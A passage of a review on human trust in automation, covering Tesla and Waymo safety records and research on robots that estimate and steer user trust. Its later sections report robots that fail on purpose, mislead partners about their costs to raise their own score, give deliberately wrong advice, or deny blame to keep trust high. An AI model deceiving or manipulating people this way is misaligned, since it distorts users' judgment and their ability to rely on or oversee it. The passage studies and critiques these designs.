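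To supervise such a car well, a driver would have to trust it less whenever its cameras were working poorly. Lee and See call this temporal specificity. Drivers can see glare and fog, but not how badly these affect the cameras. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA suggested that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's limits, or that they needed to step in.

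Secrecy makes it harder for other drivers to learn from such failures. In September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons from its reports to the regulator. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more cases, again from partly redacted federal records. Without the missing details, outsiders can't tell whether the system caused a crash or was merely on at the time.

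### Driverless taxis and possible undertrust

A passenger in a driverless taxi has nothing to supervise, so the passenger's inattention can't make the ride more dangerous. The passenger only decides whether to get in. In November 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing more than half a million such rides a week. That month, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

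Waymo made this comparison itself, and the result depends on choosing the right human drivers to compare with. The data are also weak evidence about deaths, because American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles and would have had only about three over this distance. But the gap in injuries is so wide that the comparison would have to be badly wrong for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers.

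Public opinion is much less favourable. In a February 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car, and about six in ten were afraid to. Opinion had not obviously improved by October 2026, when 64% of US adults told the polling centre AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, although that question was not about cars. If people drive themselves along the same streets because they are afraid of Waymo, they are probably choosing the more dangerous option, which would be a case of undertrust leading to disuse.

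The surveys do not establish this, because the AAA asked about self-driving cars in general. Someone who answered with a Tesla in mind had good reason to be wary, and Waymo's record does not show that other companies' cars are safe. Researchers could get better evidence by asking people in cities where Waymo operates how often they think its cars crash, comparing their answers with the record, and then seeing who accepts a ride. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, which suggests that many people who have the choice are willing to ride.

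Waymo's average also hides weaknesses in some situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A passenger would have been right to trust a Waymo across town but not past roadworks on a freeway.

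Tesla now runs driverless taxis too. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the company put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. The cars have no permanent steering wheel or pedals, and the agency is examining how Tesla certified that they meet federal safety standards. Cybercab passengers can't intervene, whereas a Tesla driver using driver assistance must watch the road at all times. Tesla owners who take a few uneventful rides in a Cybercab could easily start to expect more of their own car.

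## A table-clearing robot that plans around human trust

A machine that could estimate how much a person trusted it might warn an overconfident user and leave a careful one alone. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that uses such an estimate while clearing a table with a person who can take over at any moment. The arm chooses the next object partly by how much the person seems to trust it.

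Planning around trust is difficult because nobody can observe trust directly, it changes as the robot succeeds or fails, and a person who trusts the robot with a plastic bottle may not trust it with a wine glass. Even with a perfect estimate of trust, the robot would still have to work out whether more trust would help.

### Measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. Chen and colleagues used a questionnaire by the automation researcher Bonnie Muir, in which people rate how well they can predict the robot's behaviour, how much they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations, and how much they trust it overall. The trust score is the average of the four ratings, from 1 to 7.

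Averaging the four answers can hide a change in someone's opinion of the robot. A robot that drops every glass is predictable, so someone who has watched it might answer 7, 1, 1 and 1, which averages 2.5. If the robot improves and succeeds half the time, the same person might answer 1, 3, 3 and 3, which also averages 2.5 even though all four answers have changed.

Questions also interrupt people. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, point out that someone with a heavy workload may have no time to answer them. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, tried a quicker method. He had 21 people supervise a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths, and asked them to press a button every five to ten seconds to report whether they had gained trust, lost it or felt no change. Several said they had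 pressed "gained" or "lost" by accident because they found it hard to resist pressing something.

Behaviour is easier to record. Xu's participants could take over the steering, and how often they did so was closely related to the trust they reported, more closely than the number of failures the drone detected in itself was. But when they flew the same routes again, their trust ratings changed noticeably while they took over about as often as before, so recording only the steering would have missed the change.

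Other researchers try to measure trust from physical signals. Guo and Yang describe work that tried to tell trust from distrust using brain activity and the skin's electrical response, and other work that used eye movements. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) describes a model that sorts people into three levels of trust using their facial expressions, voice, heart rate and own ratings. Sensors don't interrupt anyone, but they can be intrusive, and their readings are noisy. A fast heartbeat may mean that a person fears the robot or that the task is hard. Flaws in people's ratings also carry over to any model trained on them.

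Kok and Soh say in their survey that researchers have not tested these measures enough. For example, they found little information on whether behavioural and bodily measures are reliable, meaning that they give consistent results when trust has not changed. People tend to call these measures "objective" and so may not think to check. Few researchers have confirmed on new data that the questions in a questionnaire group together as its designers proposed.

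They also found only one mention of measurement invariance, meaning that a scale measures the same thing in different groups or at different times. Suppose a nurse and an engineer both give a robot 5 out of 7 for doing its job. If the nurse means that it won't hurt anyone and the engineer means that it finishes most deliveries, equal scores don't show equal trust. The same problem can affect one person's scores before and after using a robot, because an hour with it may change what they think its job is. Kok and Soh don't think these gaps invalidate earlier findings. But a robot that plans around a trust score will act on any error in it, so the gaps matter more here than when researchers compare the averages of two groups.

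### Updating an estimate of trust

Xu and his supervisor Gregory Dudek introduced OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, in 2015. It estimates how much a person trusts a robot every few seconds, based on the robot's performance and the person's behaviour. The model divides the range from no trust (0) to complete trust (1) into 300 bands and gives each a probability. At first, all the bands are equally probable.

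Every three seconds, the model updates these probabilities in two steps. First, it shifts them towards higher trust if the robot is doing well and lower trust if it is failing, and spreads them out a little because people's reactions vary. Then it adjusts them to fit what the person did. If the person took over the steering, low or falling trust becomes more probable, unless they had another reason to take over, such as sending the drone to a new target. Button presses and occasional ratings also count as evidence. When the evidence conflicts, for example because the drone keeps failing while the person keeps pressing "gained", both high and low trust can be plausible under the model.

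Xu fitted a separate version to each person, using the first five of their ten sessions. For one participant, trust rose by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good flying. It fell by 0.0118 when the drone first failed, then by 0.0089 for every three more seconds of failure. At those rates, a minute of failure would lower trust by about 0.18, and a minute of good flying would restore only about 0.13.

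On the remaining sessions, OPTIMo's typical error was 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 0.12 when it made one estimate per session. An older model fitted to all participants' data together had an error of 0.14, but it used an outside measure of the drone's performance that a working robot would not normally have. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because each person gave only five ratings in those sessions, so only a very strong correlation would count as significant.

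Xu then built robots that react to the estimate. When trust drops well below its recent peak, the robot slows down and steers more smoothly, which makes it look hesitant and invites the person to help. Xu tested this with 46 people and a simulated drone, and with 12 people in a self-driving vehicle. Xu reports that it made the teams more efficient. However, these robots respond only to a loss of trust. If a supervisor trusts the robot too much, the estimate stays high and the robot doesn't change its behavior.

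Guo and Yang's model is simple enough to work through by hand. It keeps one running total for good experiences, *α*, and another for bad ones, *β*. Trust follows a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1, whose average is

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*).

Suppose a person starts with a good total of 8 and a bad total of 2, so their trust is 8/10, or 80%. Each success adds 1 to the good total, and each failure adds 2 to the bad total, because most people react more strongly to failures. After one failure, trust falls to 8/12, or 67%. It takes eight successes in a row to bring it back to 16/20, or 80%. If the robot is 80% reliable, the chance of eight successes in a row is only 17%.

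The same failure reduces an experienced user's trust less. Someone with totals of 80 and 20 also has 80% trust, but one failure lowers it only to 80/102, or 78%. This fits evidence that trust becomes more stable as people use the same machine repeatedly.

Trust can settle at a level different from the robot's true reliability. With these weights, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time will approach 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, and trust in a 70% robot will approach 54%. If the scores are estimates of reliability, this person will undertrust both robots however long they use them. But the person may give failures extra weight because failures do more harm than successes do good, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether they are doing this or underestimating the robots.

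Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who each controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072, while OPTIMo's was 0.139. This comparison is unfair to OPTIMo because Guo and Yang removed its information about when people took over, which is some of its best evidence.

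Their own model still depends on asking people. When people rated their trust only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. It also fit some participants less well, including some whose trust swung up and down and four who almost always reported very little trust, whatever the drones did. *TIP* (2023) extends the same arithmetic to teams of several people and robots, in which people also learn from how much their teammates trust a robot. It assumes that teammates report their trust honestly.

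### Clearing the table

The table in Chen and colleagues' study holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The person and robot score points as a team, as follows:

| | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
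| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting the robot try to clear the glass is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. For the can, the threshold is 67%. A bottle can't break or spill, so the person loses nothing by letting the robot try, and the robot can safely show what it can do.

The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can see which objects remain but not the person's trust, which the model represents as a level from 1 to 7, so it keeps a probability for each level. Before each move, it considers how likely the person is to step in at each level of trust, how many points the team would then score, and how the result would affect trust when the robot reaches for the remaining objects. An algorithm called SARSOP makes the calculation manageable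 by concentrating on the situations that good plans are likely to lead to.

The researchers used data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, decided whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further if it had been high. The researchers then built a model that turns a person's trust into a belief about the robot's chance of success, and that belief into a probability of letting it continue. In the model, someone who gives the robot a 50% chance with the glass expects to lose 3 points and lets it try about 5% of the time. Someone who gives it a 90% chance expects to gain 1.8 points and lets it try about 86% of the time.

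This model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored trust. It also had more adjustable parameters, which usually improves the fit. The data therefore give only modest support to the idea that the robot needs to track trust.

The experiments provide better support. The researchers compared their robot with one that ignored trust and cleared the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. It estimated trust from events alone, without using anyone's questionnaire answers.

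Among 201 people who watched videos online, those with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than those with the other robot. Among 20 people who worked with the real arm, nobody with the trust-aware robot stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments, but their average trust was not clearly higher. Early successes raised trust more than later ones, so the other robot gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it take the glass first. The trust-aware robot did better because people had already seen it succeed by the time it reached for the glass.

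These results don't show that the robot needed such an elaborate plan, because the researchers did not test a fixed rule to start with the easiest objects, which might have worked just as well. Both robots succeeded every time, so every intervention was a mistake. *Planning with trust for human-robot collaboration* (2018), an earlier conference paper by the same team, covered only this flawless robot, and the longer version added failures. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a similar hidden trust score to plan a robot's movements when its human partner may take over.

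### When more trust makes the team do worse

The scoring gives the team nothing when a person moves the glass, even though the glass ends up safely off the table. In practice, a person's own work is often worth nearly as much as the robot's. Suppose the team earns 10 when the robot moves the glass successfully, loses 20 when it breaks the glass, and earns 8 when the person moves it. If the robot succeeds with probability *p* and the person steps in with probability *q*, the average result is

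8*q* + (1 − *q*)(10*p* − 20(1 − *p*)).

Now suppose a person with high trust steps in 10% of the time and a person with low trust 80% of the time.

| Robot's success rate | Average if the person never steps in | Average with high trust | Average with low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | −1 | 6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.45 | 8.1 |

High trust helps only if the robot succeeds more than 93.3% of the time, because below that point the person does better alone. Trusting the 60% robot too much loses the team 7 points, while trusting the 95% robot too little loses it 0.35. A designer who maximised trust regardless of the robot's ability would therefore risk a large loss for a small gain.

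Chen and colleagues found the same conflict when they simulated a robot that broke the glass 90% of the time. In one version, the robot reached for the glass first, because people trust it least at the start and are most likely to step in. The researchers then allowed it to fail on purpose, and lowered the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3 so that dropping one would lose little reward. The robot now started with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass, so that the person would probably step in. If the person stepped in for the can, the robot did not need to reduce their trust, so it skipped the deliberate failures.

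Over 10,000 simulated runs, the plan that maximised the team's score lost an average of 1.36 points per table, compared with 1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The difference is small, equal to about three fewer broken glasses per hundred tables. The people were also simulated, so it is uncertain whether real people would respond to deliberate failures as the plan requires. The robot needed such a roundabout method partly because it could not speak. Asking the person to take the glass would have been simpler, and the robot could have done it without losing any bottles.

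A newer experiment contains a similar conflict, although its designers were studying something else. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, asked people to deliver medicines in a simulated hospital while doing a counting task. For each of 60 deliveries, participants could let a robot drive itself or steer it by hand. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand always earned 30. The robot succeeded in 75% of its autonomous deliveries.

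The researchers used data from 16 people to fit a model in which trust is either high or low and depends on what happened in the previous delivery. People in the high-trust state sent the robot on every simple delivery and 91% of complex ones, while those in the low-trust state sent it about half the time.

By the experiment's scoring, the people with low trust made better decisions. Sending the robot earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, compared with 30 for steering by hand. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth sending. On simple deliveries, the model's high-trust people would average 12.5 points and its low-trust people about 21. Steering takes effort that the points don't reflect, so some participants may have sent the robot for convenience. Still, a robot that used this model to raise trust after its failures would lower its users'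 scores.

The more trust participants reported on a scale from 1 to 10, the higher the model's estimated probability that they were in the high-trust state. This match is only approximate, because the researchers averaged the results over groups of three deliveries and fitted their curve to medians. The model's states also come from people's decisions to send the robot, so they may partly reflect a habit of relying on it, whatever the reason.

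### Trust in one task and not in another

All these models reduce a person's trust in a robot to one number. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), Soh, Xie and colleagues tested whether one number is enough. They recruited 32 people and used two machines: a real household robot that fetched objects and moved around a room, and a simulated self-driving car that parked and drove through junctions. Participants sorted the tasks by type and difficulty and rated their trust in the robot for three of them. Then they watched it succeed or fail at two other tasks and rated their trust for the original three again.

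People carried their trust over mainly to similar tasks. After watching the household robot do one task, they trusted it about equally with tasks of the same type and difficulty, with a difference of 0.28 points on a scale of 1 to 7. For tasks of a different type, the difference was 1.78 points. After a success, trust also carried over better to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving simulation, trust in an easier task differed from trust in the observed one by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 for a harder task. The pattern seemed to reverse after failures, but this result was not statistically reliable.

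General trust, as measured by Muir's questionnaire, was a poor guide to trust in unfamiliar tasks. It correlated at 0.93 or more with trust in tasks like those participants had just watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different type. Asking participants to sort the tasks first may have encouraged them to give consistent answers within each group. They also had nothing to lose if the robot failed, and they rated their trust without having to act on it.

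Soh and colleagues replaced the single number with a function that gives a level of trust for any task. One version converts a written description, such as "pick and place a glass cup", into a list of numbers, so that similar tasks end up close together. When the robot succeeds at a task, the model raises its estimate of trust for that task and, by smaller amounts, for similar ones. It can also start with lower estimates for tasks that people consider difficult. A second version uses a neural network, and a third combines the two. All three predicted trust in new tasks, and the trust of new users, better than earlier single-number models.

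A model like this can describe people's trust accurately even when that trust is misplaced. To a person, clearing a glass cup looks like nearly the same job as clearing a plastic one, but a robot whose camera has trouble with transparent objects may manage only the plastic cup.

This also makes the table-clearing plan look less convincing. Three successful bottles are fairly weak evidence that a robot can carry a wine glass, and Soh and colleagues' results suggest that people partly recognise this. The extra trust was justified in Chen and colleagues' experiments because the robot was flawless, but people would have seen the same three successes from a robot that could handle only bottles.

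People also consider what a robot is trying to do. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), participants chose whether to hand over tasks to a robot in simulated situations. Their choices in new situations depended on their overall trust and on separate estimates of the robot's capability and intention. For instance, more skilful driving would not reassure a passenger who thinks a car's software takes risks to save time.

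### Robots that manipulate trust

One objection to deliberately dropping the bottles is that a robot that can predict how its actions affect trust can also manipulate its user. Someone who watches it drop three bottles will wrongly conclude that it can't hold bottles. Because trust differs between tasks, the drops make the person's opinion of the robot more accurate for the glass but less accurate for the bottles. If trust were a single number, the drops would simply correct it.

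Chen and colleagues assume that the person and the robot want the same result, so people have no reason to expect deception. This defence is reasonable when both want an unbroken glass, and the person might well approve of the trick if someone explained it. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, examine what happens when the person and the robot have different goals.

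In the main example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't carry at the same time. Both gain a point for every plate on the table. Each also loses points for their own effort, equal to a fixed coefficient times the square of the number of plates they carry in a round. The coefficient is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot knows both coefficients, but the person doesn't know the robot's.

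| | Plates the robot carries | Plates the person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's cost | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person trusts the robot | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

If the person knows the robot's cost, the robot carries two plates in each round and scores 4 − 0.2 × (2² + 2²) = 2.4. If the person doesn't know the cost, the robot scores higher by bringing one plate and then stopping. A trusting person assumes that the robot isn't trying to influence them. An honest robot would bring only one plate if its cost were above a third, so the person estimates the cost at two thirds, over three times its true value, and carries two plates to help. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and together they carry one fewer plate. The robot misled the person because that was the best way to increase its score, although nobody programmed it to deceive.

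Being suspicious of the robot helps only sometimes. Losey and Sadigh also consider a fully rational person, who realises that the robot may be trying to influence them. If this person thinks every cost from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely, the robot can still mislead them and carry only one plate. If they already have good reason to believe its cost is low, the robot can't mislead them and carries all four. A trusting person is misled in both cases. Accurate information about a robot therefore protects people best when they also consider that it might be misleading them.

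Losey and Sadigh see a good use for this kind of influence. People can come to rely too much on an assistive robot, and one that appeared to need help might get them to do more for themselves. In their user study, participants became more involved when the robot planned on the assumption that they trusted it. A patient could agree to this in advance as part of treatment, which is very different from a company using the same method to make its product seem more capable, or more helpless, than it is.

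Manipulation can also arise in a robot that only gives advice. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier work on how people with low trust might either ignore a robot's advice or do the opposite. A robot that predicts they will do the opposite can get the intended action by recommending the wrong one. This might work for a while, but each piece of bad advice gives the person another good reason to distrust the robot. According to *ToP-ToM*, the researchers found that such manipulation harmed long-term cooperation, and they used a different trust-aware policy, learned by trial and error, to overcome the problem.

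Mangalindan and colleagues found in their hospital experiment that when the robot failed, denying responsibility preserved high trust better than explaining or apologising. They advise designers not to use denial when the robot is at fault. Rewarding a planner only for keeping trust high would not discourage it from using denial in such cases.

One solution is to reward the robot for giving people an accurate picture of its abilities. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, whose team includes both Kok and Soh, added such a reward to a planner similar to Chen and colleagues'. It measures the overlap between the robot's true chances of success and failure and the chances that the person is likely to believe. Suppose the robot succeeds 60% of the time but the person thinks it succeeds 90% of the time. The overlap is the smaller of the two success rates plus the smaller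 of the two failure rates:

min(0.6, 0.9) + min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.7.

If the person believes the correct figure, the overlap is 1. If they think the robot succeeds only 30% of the time, the overlap falls to 0.7 again, so the robot gains nothing by replacing overtrust with equally large undertrust.

This robot can also fail on purpose, but its reward favours failures from which the person learns something true. Lee and colleagues suggest that a robot could make a movement that shows it can't do something, instead of dropping an object. They tested the approach with 28 people who had to complete a shopping task with a robot. Only the person knew the shopping list and they could not tell the robot directly. Each partner also could not pick up certain items. Teams scored more points with the new planner, and there was some evidence that people trusted the robot more.

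The accuracy reward reduces the incentive to mislead but does not remove it. The robot also earns points for the task, and these could outweigh the accuracy reward it loses by giving a false impression. The planner also assumes that people update their beliefs by the rules of probability, which Guo and Yang's unpredictable and permanently distrustful participants did not seem to do. Most importantly, the designers have to know the robot's true abilities. If they think it succeeds 90% of the time when it actually succeeds 60% of the time, the planner will reward it for persuading people of the wrong figure.

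## Warnings, explanations and apologies that adjust trust

A robot that can speak or show messages could lower someone's trust by warning them when not to rely on it, instead of by dropping bottles. Researchers have tested such warnings, as well as demonstrations, explanations and apologies.

A warning, explanation or apology should make people rely on the robot more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Suppose people follow a robot 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. If a warning reduces this to 40% in both cases, they have become more cautious but no better at spotting the robot's errors. If they still follow it 80% of the time when it is right but only 30% when it is wrong, the warning has worked. Many experiments test only one of the two cases, so they can't distinguish better calibration from general caution or general confidence.

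### Warnings based on people's choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, inferred miscalibrated trust from people's choices instead of asking them about it. Their method uses the robot's actual success rate, the user's estimate of that rate, and the user's own success rate at the same task. Users presumably hand a task to the robot when they think it would do better than they would, and otherwise keep it. A program that has both actual success rates can then check whether the user is right.

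| | User is actually better | Robot is actually better |
|---|---|---|
| User relies on the robot | Overtrust | No error |
| User does the task by hand | No error | Undertrust |

This test misses some of what is usually called overtrust. If a robot is right 80% of the time, the user thinks it is right 95% of the time, and the user would be right 75% of the time, the program does not detect overtrust because relying on the robot is still the better choice. The test can also find overtrust where there is none. Suppose a user knows that a robot is right only half the time, but wrongly thinks they would do even worse themselves. The program classes this as overtrust, although the user judges the robot accurately and only their self-confidence is too low. The people who deferred to random advice about drone strikes may also have had too little confidence in themselves.

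Okamura and Yamada tested the method with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road automatically or looked at the picture and decided for themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's success rate fell to 50%. The researchers had told participants that people inspecting by hand were right about 75% of the time. In the storm, participants who did so were right 86% of the time.

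The program counted choosing automatic inspection during the storm as an error. If the participant had also made this error at either of the previous two checkpoints, the program gave a cue, a brief signal to reconsider. The cue came just after the choice, in time to influence the next one. Four groups each received a different kind of cue, and a fifth received none. The table shows how often each group inspected by hand, and how often its results were right late in the storm, when cues were possible.

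| Cue | By hand in good weather | By hand in the storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The message, "This choice might not be a good idea," was the only cue that produced significantly more manual inspections than no cue. People also needed it less over time, since the share of this group receiving a cue fell from 45% at the tenth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it worked because it referred to the participant's choice, whereas the triangle and the tone only signalled that something was wrong.

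An indicator on everyone's screen showed the drone's reliability throughout, and the storm was visible and loud. Even so, the group without cues increased its manual inspections only slightly, and the increase could easily have been chance. A constant display may have little effect because people can see the information without connecting it to their next decision.

Doing more inspections by hand should have improved accuracy. If people are right 86% of the time and the drone 50%, a group that does 63% of its inspections by hand should be right 0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.50 = 73% of the time, and a group that does 22% by hand should be right 58% of the time. The actual figures were close, at 72% and 60%. The differences in accuracy among the five groups were not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 30 people and this part of the storm covered only six checkpoints. The message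 did significantly improve how well the person and drone together distinguished damaged roads from sound ones.

The researchers also excluded 78 of the 194 people who started, because they flew too far off course to inspect 15 checkpoints in time, and this weakens the sample. Some reliance on the drone was also reasonable, because participants were supposed to finish 22 checkpoints in eight and a half minutes. Participants had time for only about 14 manual inspections, by the researchers' estimates of how long each step took. The time limit could justify using the drone occasionally in the storm, but not for 78% of inspections.

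A larger problem is that the storm never ended and the cues appeared only when the drone was the worse choice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have gone back to the drone once the weather cleared. Someone who had simply learned to press the other button would have done just as well. The researchers also did not ask participants how reliable they thought the drone was, so the message may have changed how much participants relied on the drone without changing how much they trusted it.

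Outside a simulation, the program would have to estimate both success rates. Okamura and Yamada propose calculating the machine's rate from models of its sensors and the person's from practice runs. They also suggest multiplying the person's rate by a coefficient that reflects how willing that person is to do the work. With a coefficient of 0.5, a success rate of 86% would be treated as 43%, and the program would no longer warn the person against relying on a drone that is right half the time. This makes sense for a tedious job with low stakes, but it would be dangerous in a car, because a driver who wanted to read messages would get fewer warnings.

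### Predicting when a warning will help

Okamura and Yamada's program responds only after a person has made the same mistake twice. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to prevent mistakes by predicting what the person would do next. Their experiment used an AI program, not a robot. Participants saw 60 images of distorted letters and numbers and decided whether to type each image's characters or let the AI do it. The cue was the AI's confidence in its own answer.

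Before each image, a model trained on other people's choices predicted how likely the participant was to use the AI with and without the cue. The system compared both predictions with the AI's chance of success, and showed the cue if it would bring the person's reliance sufficiently closer to that chance. For one image, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The model predicted a 65.7% chance that the participant would use the AI with the cue, and a 34.9% chance without it. The cue would therefore reduce the gap from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, so the system showed it, and the participant correctly chose the AI.

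Fukuchi and Yamada scored people on whether they used the AI when it would succeed and avoided it when it would fail. In an earlier group that received cues at random, people who saw fewer cues made worse choices. Among the 52 people whose cues the system selected, the number of cues made little difference. In one successful example, the system showed high confidence for the first image of an easy type, then gave no cues for three similar ones. The participant left all four to the AI.

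Giving fewer cues is useful for a robot that talks, because few people would want to hear a percentage before every task. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out that monitoring constant cues can also add to a person's workload. But the system's predictions can be badly wrong. After one participant had watched the AI fail three times in a row and started typing the answers, the system still predicted about a 96% chance that they would use the AI for the fifth image.

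The system is also designed to meet the wrong goal, which is for people to use an AI about as often as it succeeds. They would use an AI that is right 70% of the time for about 70% of the images. But participants who typed the characters themselves were right 84% of the time, so they should never have used such an AI. Using it for 70% of the images would make them right 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.84 = 74% of the time, 10 points worse than doing everything themselves. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method ignores the person's own ability, which Okamura and Yamada's method includes. A better system would predict the person's next choice and check whether it matched the option more likely to succeed, the person or the AI.

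### Showing people what a robot can't do

Both of these systems give people information about the task in front of them. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, explain why overall accuracy is a poor substitute. Knowing that a machine is right 99% of the time does not help anyone decide whether it is wrong in the present case. That case may also be unlike any in its training data, so the 99% may not apply.

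One alternative is to show people in advance how the robot behaves in the situations that matter most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a situation critical if the robot's choice of action makes a large difference there. Many robots learn to estimate *Q*, the total reward they can expect after taking a particular action in a particular situation. A situation is critical if

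highest *Q* − average *Q* > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose a car on an empty road gives values of 10, 9 and 9 to keeping its speed, slowing down and speeding up. The best value is only 0.7 above the average. Behind a braking lorry, the values might be 10 for slowing down, −50 for keeping its speed and −80 for speeding up. The best value is now 50 above the average, so the situation is critical.

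A future passenger could check a selection of these situations against common sense. If the car treats stopping at an empty pedestrian crossing as critical, it has learned something wrong. If it never treats a person crossing elsewhere as critical, the passenger should be ready to take over when someone does.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea with two versions of software for a simulated car on a motorway. They had trained one version for longer, and it handled some simple traffic situations that the other could not. Overall, the two performed similarly, with the better version crashing once every 700 time steps and the worse once every 640. Sixty people learned about both versions by seeing ten critical situations, ten random ones or a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations.

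Only the people who had seen critical situations said they would take over significantly more often from the worse software than from the better one. This difference was appropriate, but they were also less inclined to take over from either version than the other two groups were, so they may still have relied too much on the worse one. They also gave the better software higher general trust ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

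People have more trouble noticing what is missing from such a selection. In an earlier experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong, Huang and colleagues showed some participants a critical situation in which the software moved the wrong way, and those participants' trust fell sharply. Others saw a selection that omitted an important situation, which implied that the software had not learned to handle it. They rated the software no lower than people who saw a faultless selection did. A robot can't demonstrate a danger it has never learned about, so people are most likely to miss the most serious gaps in its ability.

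A robot can also show its limits when it reaches them. If it grips a cup that is too heavy and stops, an onlooker may not know what it was trying to do or why it stopped. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, calculated movements that make both clear. The robot's hand stays where it is, while its elbow, shoulder and base move in the direction the hand would have gone. With the heavy cup, the elbow rises as though the robot were straining to lift it. With a shelf that won't move, the whole body leans towards the shelf. The robot then returns to its starting position and repeats the attempt twice.

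In a user study, these movements helped people understand what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't. Unlike the deliberately dropped bottles, they give an accurate impression, at least when the robot has correctly identified the problem. People also thought better of the robot and were more willing to work with it again, which is only desirable if they remember not to give it heavy cups. The method covers only tasks in which the hand gets stuck, so it would not help with a robot that puts a plate in the wrong cupboard without realising it.

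### Explanations that persuade without informing

A robot's explanation can persuade people who have learned nothing from it, although designers often hope that explanations will earn a robot the right amount of trust. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested explanations in a simulated office. The robot first led each participant to a meeting room by a roundabout route that included a figure of eight around some cubicles. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other. Depending on the participant's group, the robot showed either no message or one of four messages.

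| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| … because I am a robot? | 25% |
| … because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| … because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

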